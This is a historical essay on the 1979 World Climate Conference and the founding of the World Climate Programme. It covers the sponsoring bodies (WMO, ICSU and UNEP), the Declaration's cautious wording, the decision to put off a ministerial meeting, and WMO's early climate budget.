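# The 1979 World Climate Conference, the World Climate Programme and the Institutions behind Villach

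## The sponsors and the climate question before 1979

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, held the World Climate Conference, a meeting of experts, in Geneva in February 1979. Later that year, WMO's member states created the World Climate Programme, a lasting framework for climate data, climate research and studies of how climate affects society. According to WMO's *World Climate Programme (WCP)*, the programme's first co-sponsors were WMO, the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The three bodies also sponsored expert meetings in Villach, Austria, in 1980, 1983 and 1985. The 1985 meeting helped lead to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which WMO and UNEP set up in 1988 to assess climate science for governments.

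The scientists at Villach in 1985 attended in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments, yet they could count on a host, money and a hearing from governments. Their science was probably not new enough to explain this. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, argues that the meeting did not much change the scientific conclusions about climate. She attributes its influence partly to the international make-up of the group and to some participants' efforts to press the findings on others afterwards. If she is right, it makes sense to look at the organisations behind the meeting.

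Those organisations amounted to standing machinery, meaning bodies, staff, funds and reporting lines that exist before anyone issues a warning and continue after the meeting that issues it. Such machinery has four parts. The first is a sponsor that calls a meeting in its own name, as WMO did in 1979. The second is a recurring budget, which doesn't require a fresh appeal each time. The World Meteorological Congress, the assembly of WMO's member states, meets every four years and sets one. The third is staff who carry plans forward between meetings, as a small office in Geneva did for international atmospheric research from the late 1960s. The fourth is a regular channel to people in government who can act on the findings. WMO had one because the delegates who represent states there are usually the heads of their national weather services. One can look for the same four parts behind an expert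 warning in another field, including machine intelligence, and see which were missing.

### What each sponsor could do

WMO could bind national weather services to a common plan. Its predecessor, the International Meteorological Organization, dated from the 1870s and had no official standing with any government. Spencer Weart's *International Cooperation* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) describes how it relied on haphazard voluntary contributions and its efforts often came to nothing. A 1947 convention made meteorology a matter between governments, and WMO took over in 1951. Its core activity became the World Weather Watch, a worldwide exchange of observations from balloons, satellites and ground stations.

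National agencies did the work, linked by common standards and rules of procedure. WMO had no power to give them orders, but a delegate who agreed to a standard in Geneva was often the person who ran the stations at home.

ICSU was a non-governmental federation of scientific academies and unions. It could recruit independent scientists, most of them academics, from many disciplines. It had done so for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when several thousand scientists from 67 nations persuaded their governments to pay for coordinated observations of the Earth. Climate ranked low among the year's aims, but the International Science Council, of which ICSU is now part, notes that the money started Charles David Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which showed that the gas was accumulating in the air. In 1969 ICSU added a Scientific Committee on Problems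 of the Environment (SCOPE), which promoted the first extensive studies of how carbon moves through air, sea and living things.

UNEP, the newest of the sponsors, came out of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment, held in Stockholm in 1972. The report of a 1971 study meeting was required reading for the delegates. In it, experts from 14 nations warned that human activities could shift the climate dangerously within a century. Hirst (2012) writes in *Environmental Governance, UNEP and WMO* that WMO mainly promoted research in meteorology and climatology, while UNEP had a mandate to assess environmental problems and to prompt and coordinate action on them.

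UNEP could therefore pay for work that did not fit a weather service. Katayama (1979), in *世界気候会議と世界気候計画* ("The World Climate Conference and the World Climate Programme"), reported that UNEP had offered to fund, as far as it could, studies of climate's effects on society. Akira Katayama was a long-range forecaster at the Japan Meteorological Agency and took part in the 1979 conference, so he was writing about negotiations still in progress.

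### GARP as a precedent

WMO and ICSU had already learned to run a programme together. The Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP) began in October 1967 and lasted until 1982. Heymann (2025), in *Science diplomacy and politics*, traces it back to early 1961, when a physicist who advised the White House telephoned the meteorologist Jule Charney. President Kennedy wanted some form of international cooperation that would put space technology to a non-military use. Charney and his colleague Thomas Malone suggested a joint study of the world's weather, and the physicist saw the case for it once the talk turned to whether people might alter weather and climate, on purpose or by accident. (Heymann cautions that the evidence for these early years consists mostly of what Charney and Malone later remembered.)

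Kennedy put the idea to the United Nations that September. According to Zillman's *A History of Climate Activities* (2009), a General Assembly resolution of the same year called on WMO and ICSU to work together on monitoring, predicting and eventually controlling weather and climate. The two organizations did not agree on GARP until 1967. Their talks were slow, and ICSU, a union of mostly academic groups, often saw things differently from WMO, a confederation of government agencies.

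An international committee of scientists set the policy. A small full-time staff in Geneva helped with the planning, panels of specialists designed the individual projects, and boards of government representatives arranged funding and other support. Each participating country had its own panel to guide its share of the work. Because governments paid, scientists could choose the questions and design the experiments without having to raise all the money themselves. In the summer of 1974, 20 nations working under this arrangement sent 40 research ships and a dozen aircraft to the tropical Atlantic to find out how heat and moisture rise from the ocean into the clouds.

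GARP also trained people. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who had worked on both weather prediction and the carbon cycle, chaired its organising committee from 1968 to 1971 and later became the first chairman of the IPCC.

GARP's remit included climate from the beginning, and its organisers had rising carbon dioxide levels in mind, but weather forecasting came first. One scientist whom Weart quotes remembered climate as "a very subordinate field", and some people questioned whether WMO should continue working in climatology.

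### A subject without a committed sponsor

Weart says that climate science in the 1970s suffered because it lacked a committed sponsor. WMO, ICSU and GARP all existed by then, but governments paid for an observing system because they wanted better forecasts. Anyone who wanted to study the climate of the next century had to use whatever that system happened to produce or look for funds elsewhere.

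Weart's example is the Climatic Research Unit, which Hubert Lamb established at the University of East Anglia in 1971. It was one of very few institutions in the world devoted to climate research, and it later did pathbreaking work on the history of climate. The British government gave it very little money, so it kept going by scrambling for grants from private foundations.

A single unit in a single country cannot establish the general claim, and Weart notes that funding stagnated in most sciences during that decade. But other evidence also suggests that climate was not quite anyone's main work, though no one involved thought it unimportant. Weart counts only about 75 papers on climate change worldwide in 1975. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute at Laxenburg, near Vienna, considered making climate the subject of a major programme at the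 end of the decade. *Climatic Constraints and Human Activities* (Ausubel and Biswas, 1980) reports that people inside and outside the institute agreed it was not suitable for one. They preferred a modest core activity, with climate as a theme that other projects could share.

Climate scientists were short of money, and their lack of access to senior officials made this worse. They could often persuade the junior officials they knew, but those officials had little influence higher up. Weart finds that the United Nations system offered a better opening, and Robert M. White is an example. White headed the US Weather Bureau and then the agency responsible for all of the American government's work on the atmosphere and oceans. He was also the official American representative to WMO. He could use American commitments to influence WMO and WMO's decisions to influence the US government, so a researcher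 who convinced him had in effect reached both.

### Droughts, a request and a panel

Hunger brought climate to the attention of governments. Between 1968 and 1973, drought struck the Sahel, the belt of land along the southern edge of the Sahara. Katayama reports that it affected 60 million people, that about 100,000 starved to death and that a third of the livestock was lost. White, in a speech printed in WMO's *Proceedings of the World Climate Conference* (1979), listed other events: drought in the Soviet Union in 1972, a poor Indian monsoon in 1974 and a cold wave that ruined Brazilian coffee in 1975. World grain stocks fell from a normal 20 per cent of yearly consumption to about 10 per cent. White did not think the weather was unusual, because similar events fill the historical record. The surprise, he said, was that modern economies had remained so vulnerable to them.

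A run of very cold northern winters in the early 1970s, together with the Sahel drought, encouraged some people's theory that a new ice age was close, and the press played it up. In 1974 a special session of the UN General Assembly called on WMO to study climate change.

WMO's Executive Committee, which directs the organisation between congresses, gave the job to a panel of experts. Zillman, a former president of WMO, summarises the panel's final report, which appeared in 1977. The experts largely dismissed the speculation about global cooling and reaffirmed what most scientists already expected, that greenhouse gases would warm the planet. But their practical advice focused on natural variability. They said that the climate varies widely on its own, and that countries could cope much better if they used the climate knowledge they already had. This advice was useful to governments with failing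 harvests, and weather services could carry it out with records and forecasts they were already producing.

At its session in May and June 1977, the Executive Committee decided to convene a World Climate Conference in February 1979. According to Katayama, the committee also agreed at that session that a World Climate Programme was needed, and it scheduled the conference before the next congress of member states so that experts could settle the outline first.

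By then the emergency had passed. Grain harvests set records in 1977 and 1978, and White complained that newspapers and officials were paying less attention to climate. WMO still went ahead with preparations, as it already had a request from the General Assembly, a finished report, a committee decision and a date for the conference.

### The workshop of April 1978

Part of the planning took place at an International Workshop on Climate Issues in April 1978. Weart says WMO and ICSU organised it in Vienna, while the International Science Council places it in Laxenburg and names UNEP as a third organiser. The two texts share whole sentences in this passage, so neither does much to corroborate the other.

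Ausubel and Biswas are better witnesses. They wrote two years after the event, in a volume from IIASA, which had hosted it. Jesse Ausubel had also helped prepare the conference documents on behalf of the US National Academy of Sciences. By their account, IIASA hosted the workshop, which the Academy's Climate Research Board organised, in joint session with a preparatory meeting for the World Climate Conference, which was mainly the work of WMO.

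This establishes that the workshop was held in Laxenburg, where WMO also places a review session for the conference speakers that same month. "Vienna" is presumably the nearest city. UNEP probably did not co-sponsor the workshop. *Carbon Dioxide, Climate and Society* (Williams 1978) records that WMO, UNEP and SCOPE co-sponsored a meeting on carbon dioxide at the same institute two months earlier, which may be the source of the confusion. That explanation is a guess, but the organiser's identity is fairly secure. The Mellon Foundation, a private American charity, lists a grant to the Academy for an international climate workshop under the same board. This seems to be the same workshop. If so, a national academy and a private donor were still providing some of the support that climate work lacked elsewhere.

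Weart credits the participants with planning the 1979 conference and calling for a climate programme in its own right. They cannot have originated either idea, because WMO's Executive Committee had taken up both the year before. They more likely helped shape the conference's form. The organisers invited mostly scientists and commissioned review papers well in advance, so that people could circulate and criticise them before the conference opened. Later climate meetings copied this method.

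White then announced the conference to scientists in *The World Climate Conference* (White, 1978). The first reason he gave for holding it was worldwide concern about the effects of natural climate variations on food, energy and water. He turned next to signs that people might be changing the climate, with carbon dioxide as his example, though he thought this might require unprecedented international action.

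These organisations already knew about greenhouse warming. WMO had called for worldwide monitoring of carbon dioxide as early as 1969. But most of their programmes and committees had been set up for other purposes. Governments had built the observing network and GARP largely to forecast the weather, and they had asked WMO for a climate study because of drought and hunger. Scientists worried about carbon dioxide came to use the existing committees, offices and delegates.

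## The World Climate Conference of February 1979

The experts who gathered in Geneva on 12 February 1979 had to review what scientists knew about climate and advise on a World Climate Programme that WMO had already sketched. A small group from WMO's Executive Committee had outlined the programme in Cairo in January 1978, and the full committee approved it that May, according to a history quoted on the climate-history blog All Our Yesterdays in *January 10, 1978* (2025). The experts could fill in this outline or argue with it, and their advice would go to the World Meteorological Congress, which was due to meet in the same city two months later.

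### Organisers and participants

A committee of scientists and representatives of international bodies organised the conference and elected Robert White as chairman. White had by then moved to the US National Academy of Sciences. According to his 1978 notice, *Important Prospect*, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization helped arrange the sessions on farming, forestry and fisheries, UNESCO those on ecology and marine resources, and the World Health Organization those on health. UNEP had an interest in nearly all of these topics and supported many of the sessions. ICSU and IIASA also cooperated. At the opening, the head or a deputy head of each body sat on the platform with WMO's Secretary-General. They included Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, and Sir John Kendrew, ICSU's secretary-general.

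Zillman counts some 350 specialists from 53 countries and 24 international organisations in the first week. White's preface to the proceedings gives the number of countries as fifty, and William Kellogg of WMO's secretariat puts the attendance at nearly 400 in his 1979 report, *The World Climate Conference*. Katayama estimates that only about a third of the participants worked on weather or climate. The rest were specialists in fields such as energy, food, water, health and economics.

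Everyone attended in a personal capacity, but some held important government posts. Yuri Izrael, who reviewed climate monitoring, worked for the Soviet state weather committee and was acting first vice-president of WMO. John Mason, who presented results from climate models, ran the UK Meteorological Office.

### The first week

The organisers had commissioned 24 review papers, and the geographer Robert Kates added one more at short notice. Fourteen of the 25 dealt with the effects of climate on people, from water supply and disease to fisheries and offshore development. Six covered the climate system, its history and how to observe it. Four were about human influence on climate, and one, by the Soviet climatologist Yevgeny Fedorov, was about policy.

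In his keynote address, White said that the world's growing dependence on coal might become the most serious threat to its climate, and that the weight of evidence pointed to significant warming. He also warned his colleagues against raising fears that the science did not justify. He said they would achieve much if they could calm people's fears, but had a duty to warn the world if they found that a warning was needed.

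Fedorov, the vice-chairman, spoke next. He dismissed talk of a coming ice age as baseless and thought there were signs that the northern hemisphere had already begun to warm. He then appealed for peace and disarmament, which he said would free the money that a World Climate Programme needed. For two days, participants from the Soviet bloc kept asking questions that turned into long speeches in his support, and the conference fell behind schedule. On the third morning White ruled that discussion must stay scientific, which more or less ended the matter. Katayama, who gives this account, found Fedorov's proposal perfectly reasonable but couldn't see why he had made it there. The final Declaration still includes a sentence to the effect that international work of this kind can succeed only in a world at peace.

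Carbon dioxide came up repeatedly. The summary of discussions in WMO's proceedings records a disagreement over experiments in which modellers doubled the amount of the gas in a simulated atmosphere. Some participants wanted great caution, because the models might mishandle clouds or ocean currents, and changes in either could strengthen or weaken the warming. A consensus eventually seemed to form that the models, though simplified, probably had the climate's sensitivity about right.

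Estimates of warming still varied widely. Katayama lists eight estimates of how much the Earth's surface would warm if carbon dioxide reached 600 parts per million, roughly double the level at the time. They range from 0.7 °C to 2.9 °C. The highest came from the most detailed model, by Syukuro Manabe and R. T. Wetherald, in which the far north warmed by about 10 °C.

Participants also found it hard to confirm a global warming or cooling trend in the temperature record. Over the preceding decades, temperatures seemed to have fallen in the Northern Hemisphere and risen slightly in the Southern Hemisphere.

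The carbon accounts did not balance either. Katayama reports Bert Bolin's figures, in which fossil fuels released about 4.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year and forest destruction released another 1 to 5 billion, while the atmosphere gained only 2.2 billion. Earlier accounts had left out forest destruction, and scientists who now included it had to explain where much more carbon was going.

The discussion of energy came closest to the question of preventive action. It began with a projection that by 2030 the world's population would double and its energy use would rise at least fourfold. Participants recognised carbon dioxide as energy production's main risk to the global climate, and saw that any plan to limit the change would need worldwide agreement because a few nations could achieve little by restricting fossil fuels on their own. But they believed that nobody could yet give governments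 conclusions firm enough to guide decisions about fuel, and some thought that better harvests might offset part of the harm.

### The working groups

About 120 experts stayed for the second week. Katayama's figures for the four working groups add up to 119. Thirty-three people worked on climate data and the practical uses of climate knowledge, 28 on human influence on climate, 34 on the effects of climate on society, and 24 on research. Zillman gives the total as 100, which may come from the original plan, since White's notice proposed inviting about 100 experts besides the speakers.

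The organisers had based most of this division on the planned programme, which had components for data, applications, impacts and research. Human influence had no component of its own, but the organisers treated it as an issue common to all four and gave it a separate group for the week. Katayama expected the main questions about human influence to go to the research component after the conference.

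Some groups had much more to build on than others. GARP scientists had been debating climate research for years, so the research group could write a fairly definite plan. The plan aimed to determine how predictable climate was and how much people were changing it, over periods from a few weeks to several decades. The role of the oceans was third among its nine priorities, after the analysis of the climate system and the development of models.

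The group on society had only three days to discuss a subject that had rarely been discussed jointly, and it produced mostly general principles. Its members wanted studies of how climate interacts with food, water, energy and health, and of why some societies cope with climate better than others. White had also asked the conference to review the organising committee's draft plan of action for such studies, which was then to go to the Congress.

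Each group wrote a document of about ten pages. Katayama reports that by May these papers had gone more or less unchanged into the outline plan that WMO's member states attached to their decision on the programme.

The first week's discussion of carbon dioxide was mixed, but the group on human influence reached firmer conclusions. Its members did not think anyone could reliably predict what climate changes people would cause, or how quickly. But they thought marked changes within decades were quite possible, and they ranked carbon dioxide as the most important problem for countries to take up soon. They reasoned that fossil fuel use and deforestation would probably go on adding the gas for a long time, that the effects could be large and lasting, and that natural processes remove it very slowly.

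The group wanted more research on carbon dioxide. For other long-lived greenhouse gases, it favoured policies to cut emissions in the near future, provided they would not cause serious economic damage. Katayama mixes the group's document with material from the first week, so he may not have reproduced its position exactly. If he did, some of the experts were ready to recommend preventive measures where they expected the cost to be low. In the final Declaration, the conference asked only for careful study of emissions such as chlorofluoromethanes, then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

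### The Declaration

The experts adopted the Declaration unanimously on the last day, drawing on the working groups' documents. It opens with an appeal to nations, which says it is "urgently necessary" for them to make full use of existing knowledge of climate, to improve that knowledge significantly, and to foresee and prevent man-made changes that might harm humanity. "Urgently necessary" applies to all three requests, which has caused some confusion since.

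The conference declaration was more confident about the rise in carbon dioxide than about its effects. It stated with "some confidence" that fossil fuels, deforestation and changes in land use had raised the amount in the air by about 15 per cent in a century, and it put the current increase at about 0.4 per cent a year. It called a further increase "likely", but only "plausible" that the extra gas could contribute to a gradual warming of the lower atmosphere, especially at high latitudes. The details of any change in rainfall or temperature patterns remained poorly understood. The declaration considered it "possible" that some effects would be detectable before 2000 and significant before the middle of the twenty-first century.

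The experts were therefore most certain that carbon dioxide was rising and least certain about when its effects would be noticeable, which matched the evidence they had heard. They also mentioned the recent cooling in parts of the northern hemisphere, which they thought was natural, and said they didn't know whether it would continue.

The experts observed that if the world had to redirect much of its economy, including agriculture and energy production, doing so would take about as long as the period before significant effects appeared. If they were right, a government that waited for significant effects before changing its energy policy would act too late. The experts did not draw this conclusion. They added that a changed climate might benefit some regions and harm others, so countries might face major social and technological adjustments.

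They were more definite about deliberate interference. They thought people might one day be able to alter the climate on a large scale, but that it would be irresponsible to try before anyone understood the mechanisms and could predict the results. They also thought any such scheme would first need wide international agreement.

Most of the recommendations concerned WMO's proposed World Climate Programme, which the experts said deserved "the strongest support of all nations", as WMO's summary of the Declaration also records. They wanted research into the relative importance of natural and human causes, better climate data, wider use of climate knowledge in planning, and studies of how climate affects human activities. They asked for help so that developing countries, many of which lacked records and trained staff, could take a full part. They also urged nations to act together to protect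 soils, water and forests and to reduce pollution of the air and sea. They did not propose a limit on carbon dioxide.

### The question of a ministerial meeting

WMO's Executive Committee had asked the experts whether governments should hold a ministerial conference on climate. Scientists could recommend research, and heads of weather services could agree on how to collect data, but decisions about energy or land use would need people with wider powers.

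White called this possible recommendation especially important. He suggested that the experts consider recommending broader political action if they saw a high probability of significant climate change. If they found that science could not reliably predict the climate, he thought governments would also benefit from hearing that.

Most of the experts decided that a ministerial meeting would be premature. Katayama, the main witness on this point, says they thought they knew too little about climate and preferred to hold one after more research. He does not say which experts disagreed or how many.

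The answer was consistent with White's test, given the experts' wording on carbon dioxide. Ministers would have faced estimates of warming that differed by a factor of four, with no agreed regional effects and no proposal to vote on. But if changing the world's energy supply would take decades, ministers had reason to start talking well before the science was settled. The majority's answer left climate with weather services, research bodies and UN agencies for the time being. A few months later, WMO's member states agreed that a ministerial conference would be premature.

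### John Mason's part

One explanation for the mild wording is that Mason, a powerful sceptic, softened it. According to the blog All Our Yesterdays, he flew to Geneva and made sure that the conference did not agree that carbon dioxide was an immediate threat. The blog cites *Science as a Contact Sport*, a memoir by the American climate scientist Stephen Schneider, as evidence. Another entry on the blog, *February 12, 1979*, calls Mason unhelpful but offers no evidence.

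The accusation is believable, because Mason had been dismissive of worries about carbon dioxide. In *Climate Science*, a web exhibition on the history of the field, Heymann, Achermann and colleagues (2018) place him among scientists who used climate models mainly to understand the atmosphere, and Schneider, Kellogg and Bolin among those who used models to predict its future. Scientists with these different aims could easily have disagreed about how far a public statement should rely on the warming in a model. Schneider's memoir is therefore not neutral evidence about Mason.

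Mason's position was also changing. On 7 February 1979, days before the conference, he wrote to Kenneth Berrill, a senior government adviser, about the economic effects of climatic change. The historian Janet Martin-Nielsen, whom the blog cites, regards his engagement with carbon dioxide at this time as an about-turn.

WMO's published record does not show whether Mason got a sentence weakened. The proceedings contain the finished Declaration and the groups' final documents, but no earlier drafts to compare them with. WMO's summary of the first week mentions people who urged great caution about the carbon dioxide experiments but does not name them. Mason may have been one of them.

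He may well have argued for milder language, but the Declaration's caution can be explained without him. Other participants also doubted the models, nobody could show a clear global temperature trend, and most of the experts thought it was too early to involve ministers.

### How strong was the warning?

The experts at the conference's second week urged governments to find out more about the climate. Two of the three requests they made of nations in their Declaration were to use climate knowledge and to improve it. They also wrote that the possibility of global change "adds further urgency" to international cooperation in exploring the future climate. People have since remembered the conference as an alarm that governments ignored. The New York Times' *Losing Earth* (2019) says that scientists from 50 nations agreed unanimously in Geneva that it was "urgently necessary" to act. The vote was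 unanimous, although only the experts at the second week took part, but the quotation leaves out what they wanted nations to do.

Later summaries have strengthened the impression that the conference raised an alarm. The final statement of the Second World Climate Conference (1990) quoted the first conference's appeal to foresee and prevent harmful changes but left out its other two appeals. *Erste Weltklimakonferenz in Genf* ("First World Climate Conference in Geneva"), by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, describes experts warning of a massive rise in carbon dioxide, though it also mentions the World Climate Programme. Nothing in these summaries is invented, but a reader who saw only them would expect the original document to be much more confident.

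The conference also dealt substantially with warming, and its importance went beyond endorsing a programme. White gave man-made climate change as one of his main reasons for holding it. Many of the first week's participants seemed to regard changes to the composition of the atmosphere as the most important human influence on climate. A working group on human influence put carbon dioxide at the top of its list. Kellogg named the realisation that people could significantly alter the climate as one reason for setting up the programme.

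The endorsement of the programme still had the clearer practical effect. The experts warned of greenhouse warming, with caveats that fit the evidence, but they mainly asked governments for research, data and services. Governments could respond to those requests through organisations they already belonged to, and WMO's member states created the programme that spring. In June WMO's Secretary-General sent the Declaration and the member states' resolution to the UN's Economic and Social Council, according to the UN library's record of the World Meteorological Organization's *World Climate Programme* (1979). So it is hard to argue that governments ignored the conference. They had less to respond to on prevention because the experts asked them to prevent harmful changes but did not recommend limits on carbon dioxide or a meeting of ministers to discuss such limits.

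The conference also did not lead directly to the IPCC, although people often claim that it did. AZoCleantech's *Conference Seeks More Support for Better Climate Forcast*, a news item on preparations for WMO's third World Climate Conference, credits the 1979 meeting with the panel's creation in 1988. White told the conference that the world would need a way to produce environmental assessments that all nations would accept, but he was thinking of projects in one country that might affect the climate of another. The Declaration does not propose a standing panel to assess climate science. Zillman traces that idea to Villach in 1985, where scientists called for periodic assessments, and to the World Meteorological Congress of 1987, where member states decided that governments should guide them. The 1979 conference is connected to the IPCC through the World Climate Programme, whose sponsors convened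 the Villach meeting.

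## The mandate, offices and money of the World Climate Programme

The Eighth World Meteorological Congress opened in Geneva nine weeks after the World Climate Conference ended. Its Resolution 29 (Cg-VIII) established the World Climate Programme and gave it an outline plan for 1980 to 1983. WMO published the proceedings as *Eighth World Meteorological Congress, Geneva, 30 April-25 May 1979* (1980).

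Zillman reports that Congress wanted WMO to take the lead in promoting studies of climate change and its possible effects on society and the environment. The delegates reasoned that WMO was the UN's specialised agency for meteorology, and that meteorology covers climate as well as weather. They seem to have known this was a broad claim for an organisation of weather services, because they also asked UNESCO, the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization, UNEP and ICSU to co-sponsor the whole programme. ICSU and UNEP had already said they wanted to take part. By 1993 UNESCO and the Food and Agriculture Organization were sponsors too.

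### Four components and an office

The World Climate Data Programme was meant to supply the other three components with reliable records. The first task Katayama lists is a search for places with at least a hundred years of instrument readings. Specialists would collect these readings, check their quality and put them in a form that others could easily use. The component also covered better observing networks on land and at sea, a common system for managing and exchanging data, and new ways to monitor climate from space. Its planners gave weather, ocean and geophysical records priority over biological and economic ones, many of which lay outside WMO's field.

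The World Climate Applications Programme dealt with existing knowledge that few people used. In much of the world, weather services already had enough information to help plan a reservoir or a crop, but planners tended to undervalue it. The programme was meant to show planners what they could gain, help the services supply the information, and train people to apply it to food, water, energy and health.

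WMO led both components and expected to do most of the technical work itself. Many of its standing technical commissions already worked on uses of climate knowledge. Congress gave the data component to one of the commissions, the Commission for Special Applications of Meteorology and Climatology.

WMO and ICSU ran the research component through a joint scientific committee, as they had run GARP. Congress first called it the Climate Change and Variability Research Programme, and it later became the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP).

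Congress invited UNEP to lead the fourth component, the World Climate Impact Study Programme, which took up the studies of climate and society that the experts had asked for in February. The planners suggested case studies and numerical models, with a regular review of the results. Katayama thought the work would also need UNESCO, IIASA and the UN agencies for food and health. Impact studies had neither the kind of worldwide network of services that supported the data work nor a ten-year-old international programme like GARP.

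A World Climate Programme Office provided liaison among the four. It could tell UNEP and ICSU what the others were planning but could hardly give them orders, because both had their own governing bodies.

### From weather services to the Economic and Social Council

The programme reported to governments mainly through the channels that WMO already used for weather. If its data specialists wanted more ocean measurements, for example, they could make their case in a technical commission. The Executive Committee could then add the work to WMO's plans and budget for the coming year. Work that needed more money than the committee could authorise would normally have to wait for the next Congress. The heads of weather services who voted for the measurements there could then have their own services start making them, as long as a weather service could do the job.

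WMO also reported to the UN Economic and Social Council, in which governments oversee the UN's economic and social work. It sent the Council a 12-page submission, E/1979/84, in June 1979, less than four weeks after Congress closed. The Council adopted decision 1979/62 on WMO's programme that year, and a second decision, 1980/180, on 25 July 1980. A month later, the committee through which UN agencies coordinated their work received WMO's four-page *Paper on development of the World Climate Programme since May 1979* (1980).

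So the programme came before governments outside WMO in each of its first two years without anyone having to campaign for it. But the 1979 document went to the Council under an agenda item on cooperation and coordination within the UN system, which suited a discussion of which agency should do what but was unlikely to lead to a debate about coal or forests. Diplomats heard that a climate programme existed, but energy ministers did not have to respond to it.

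### What Congress put off

Congress considered two steps that would have brought governments closer to the programme. One was the ministerial conference on climate that most of the experts had thought premature, and the other was a single body of governments and international agencies to coordinate all four components. Zillman says Congress judged both premature.

Katayama's account of the coordinating body differs slightly from Zillman's. He says the delegates discussed the matter in detail, recognised that such a body was necessary, and asked the Executive Committee to look into it. The two accounts are compatible if Congress accepted the need but declined to set up a body that spring. Katayama wrote within months of the decision, when the question was still open, while Zillman knew the outcome.

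Neither of them explains Congress's reasons at length, though the circumstances suggest some. The experts can't have learned much more about climate since February, so the delegates would have been overruling their own advisers if they had called ministers together. Many delegates ran weather services and probably weren't in a position to summon ministers of energy and agriculture, though this last point is conjecture.

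A coordinating body posed a different problem, because WMO could not easily create a board to supervise partners that had not yet joined. According to Katayama, the body would have represented the participating countries and the governmental and non-governmental organisations. In May 1979 Congress was still asking most of those organisations to become sponsors. Katayama says that the early stage of the programme had to be used to work out how the partners would cooperate.

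Congress chose to start the four components promptly and leave the links between them to the office. This let research begin before the impact studies had staff and money, but it also left no single group of governments responsible for the whole programme. If the impact component fell behind, WMO's member states could complain, but UNEP was in charge of it.

WMO's Executive Committee was to consider setting up a technical and scientific advisory committee to plan and manage WMO's own climate activities and draw other agencies into the data and applications components. An advisory committee for those two components existed by 1991 and may have grown out of this proposal.

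### National climate programmes

Congress urged every country to set up its own climate programme within the international one. WMO depended on these national programmes because its members owned the weather stations and employed most of the people who would do the work. A national programme could also bring in people who did not report to the head of the weather service, such as university researchers and farming or energy officials.

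In November 1979 the Japan Meteorological Agency set up a panel of scholars and government officials to consider how it should respond to climate change and to the World Climate Programme. Separately, a subcommittee under the Science Council of Japan was drafting a national plan for climate research, which it hoped to start in 1983.

The US National Climate Program Act became law in September 1978, eight months before the World Climate Programme existed. By the end of 1979, the first five-year plan under the act was in progress. Katayama calls this a domestic version of the international programme.

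The European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, also acted before Congress. The European Commission's *Proposal for a multiannual research programme in the field of climatology* (1978), dated 11 September, covers 1979 to 1983. The Commission, the Communities' executive, wanted to understand why climate varies and how the variations might affect Europe's land, water and energy. It also wanted research on how people influence climate, especially through carbon dioxide. It feared that pollution from growing energy use might one day create "a kind of climatic barrier to long-term energy growth".

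The Commission proposed to spend up to 8 million European units of account, an accounting currency whose unit was worth somewhat more than a US dollar. It planned first to find out what research the member states already had under way, to avoid duplication, and then to share the cost of additional projects with public and private institutes rather than build a laboratory. Some of the money would pay for coordination. The supporting activities were to be an interdisciplinary group on the impacts of climate and an inventory of Europe's climate records. These plans resembled the research, impact and data components that Congress approved the following May.

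The Commission's survey of existing work shows why coordination seemed worth funding. Only two sets of European models of the global atmospheric circulation were available for climate studies, those of the British Meteorological Office and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Groups in France and West Germany were developing others. Research on past climates was scattered among small groups and individuals, except at the Climatic Research Unit in East Anglia, and the Commission thought the field received disproportionately little support. The United States had several overlapping national plans, including one from the Department of Energy to study the effects of carbon dioxide.

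These efforts came too early to be responses to Congress's appeal. Congress was asking other countries to do what some of the richest had already begun, and many seem to have been slow to follow. In April 1993, fourteen years later, delegates from 134 countries who met to discuss the future of the World Climate Programme were still calling for national climate programmes in all countries.

### WMO's climate budget

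WMO's Congress set a budget ceiling for each four-year period, and the Executive Committee approved a budget under that ceiling each year. United Nations (1979), a report by the committee that examined the agencies' budgets for the General Assembly, gives a ceiling of $74.4 million for 1980–83 and a budget of $17,495,000 for 1980. The 1980 budget included $728,200, about 4 per cent of the total, for a new line called "World Climate", the smallest of WMO's five scientific and technical programmes.

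| WMO scientific and technical programme | 1979 (US$) | 1980 (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| World Weather Watch | 1,561,174 | 2,519,100 |
| Research and development | 2,434,036 | 1,744,300 |
| Meteorological applications and environment | 1,689,572 | 1,316,300 |
| Hydrology and water resources | 712,748 | 821,000 |
| World Climate | none | 728,200 |

Some of the climate money may not have been new. The lines for research and for meteorological applications together fell by just over $1 million in the same year, so WMO may have moved some existing work under the new heading. This is hard to check because the United Nations report does not break down the climate line. The report also does not give climate's share for the other three years. If the share had stayed the same, climate would have received about $3.1 million over the whole period.

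The staffing decisions also suggest a modest start. Congress raised the limit on permanent posts in the secretariat from 238 to 246, but WMO attributed the increase to the needs of the World Weather Watch, agriculture and hydrology, and its regional activities, and did not mention climate. The limit excluded staff for the work that WMO shared with ICSU, so the research component may have had staff not counted here.

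Roughly three quarters of the budgets of the UN and its agencies went on staff. If the climate budget line was typical, about $550,000 of its $728,200 paid for people. The money would have supported a small group that organised meetings, wrote plans and kept in touch with governments, but it would have covered little of the cost of a research ship or a satellite. In 1979 WMO had to find an extra $802,000, more than the whole climate line, merely because the dollar had fallen against the Swiss franc, in which it paid its Geneva staff.

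However, the climate line understates WMO's total support for climate work. The World Weather Watch, which received more than three times as much, was responsible for describing and monitoring climate as well as providing data for forecasts. Climate scientists benefited from it without paying for it.

The World Climate Programme also benefited from governments' interest in the weather through their subscriptions to WMO. Britain's subscription and its contribution to weather stations overseas came to £604,681 in 1980–81, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1982). The minister justified the spending by the free exchange of weather data, without which, he said, Britain's own services would be less efficient and much more expensive. He did not mention climate research. But part of the subscription went into the general budget that paid for WMO's climate work, so a government could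 help fund the programme without deciding that climate change was urgent.

Because the experts' conference came before Congress, the programme could enter the budget at the start of a four-year period. If the experts had met that summer instead, Congress would not have set another spending ceiling until 1983. In the meantime, the Executive Committee could have moved money between programmes, but over the whole four years it could have spent no more than $500,000 above the ceiling on urgent, unforeseen activities of any kind.

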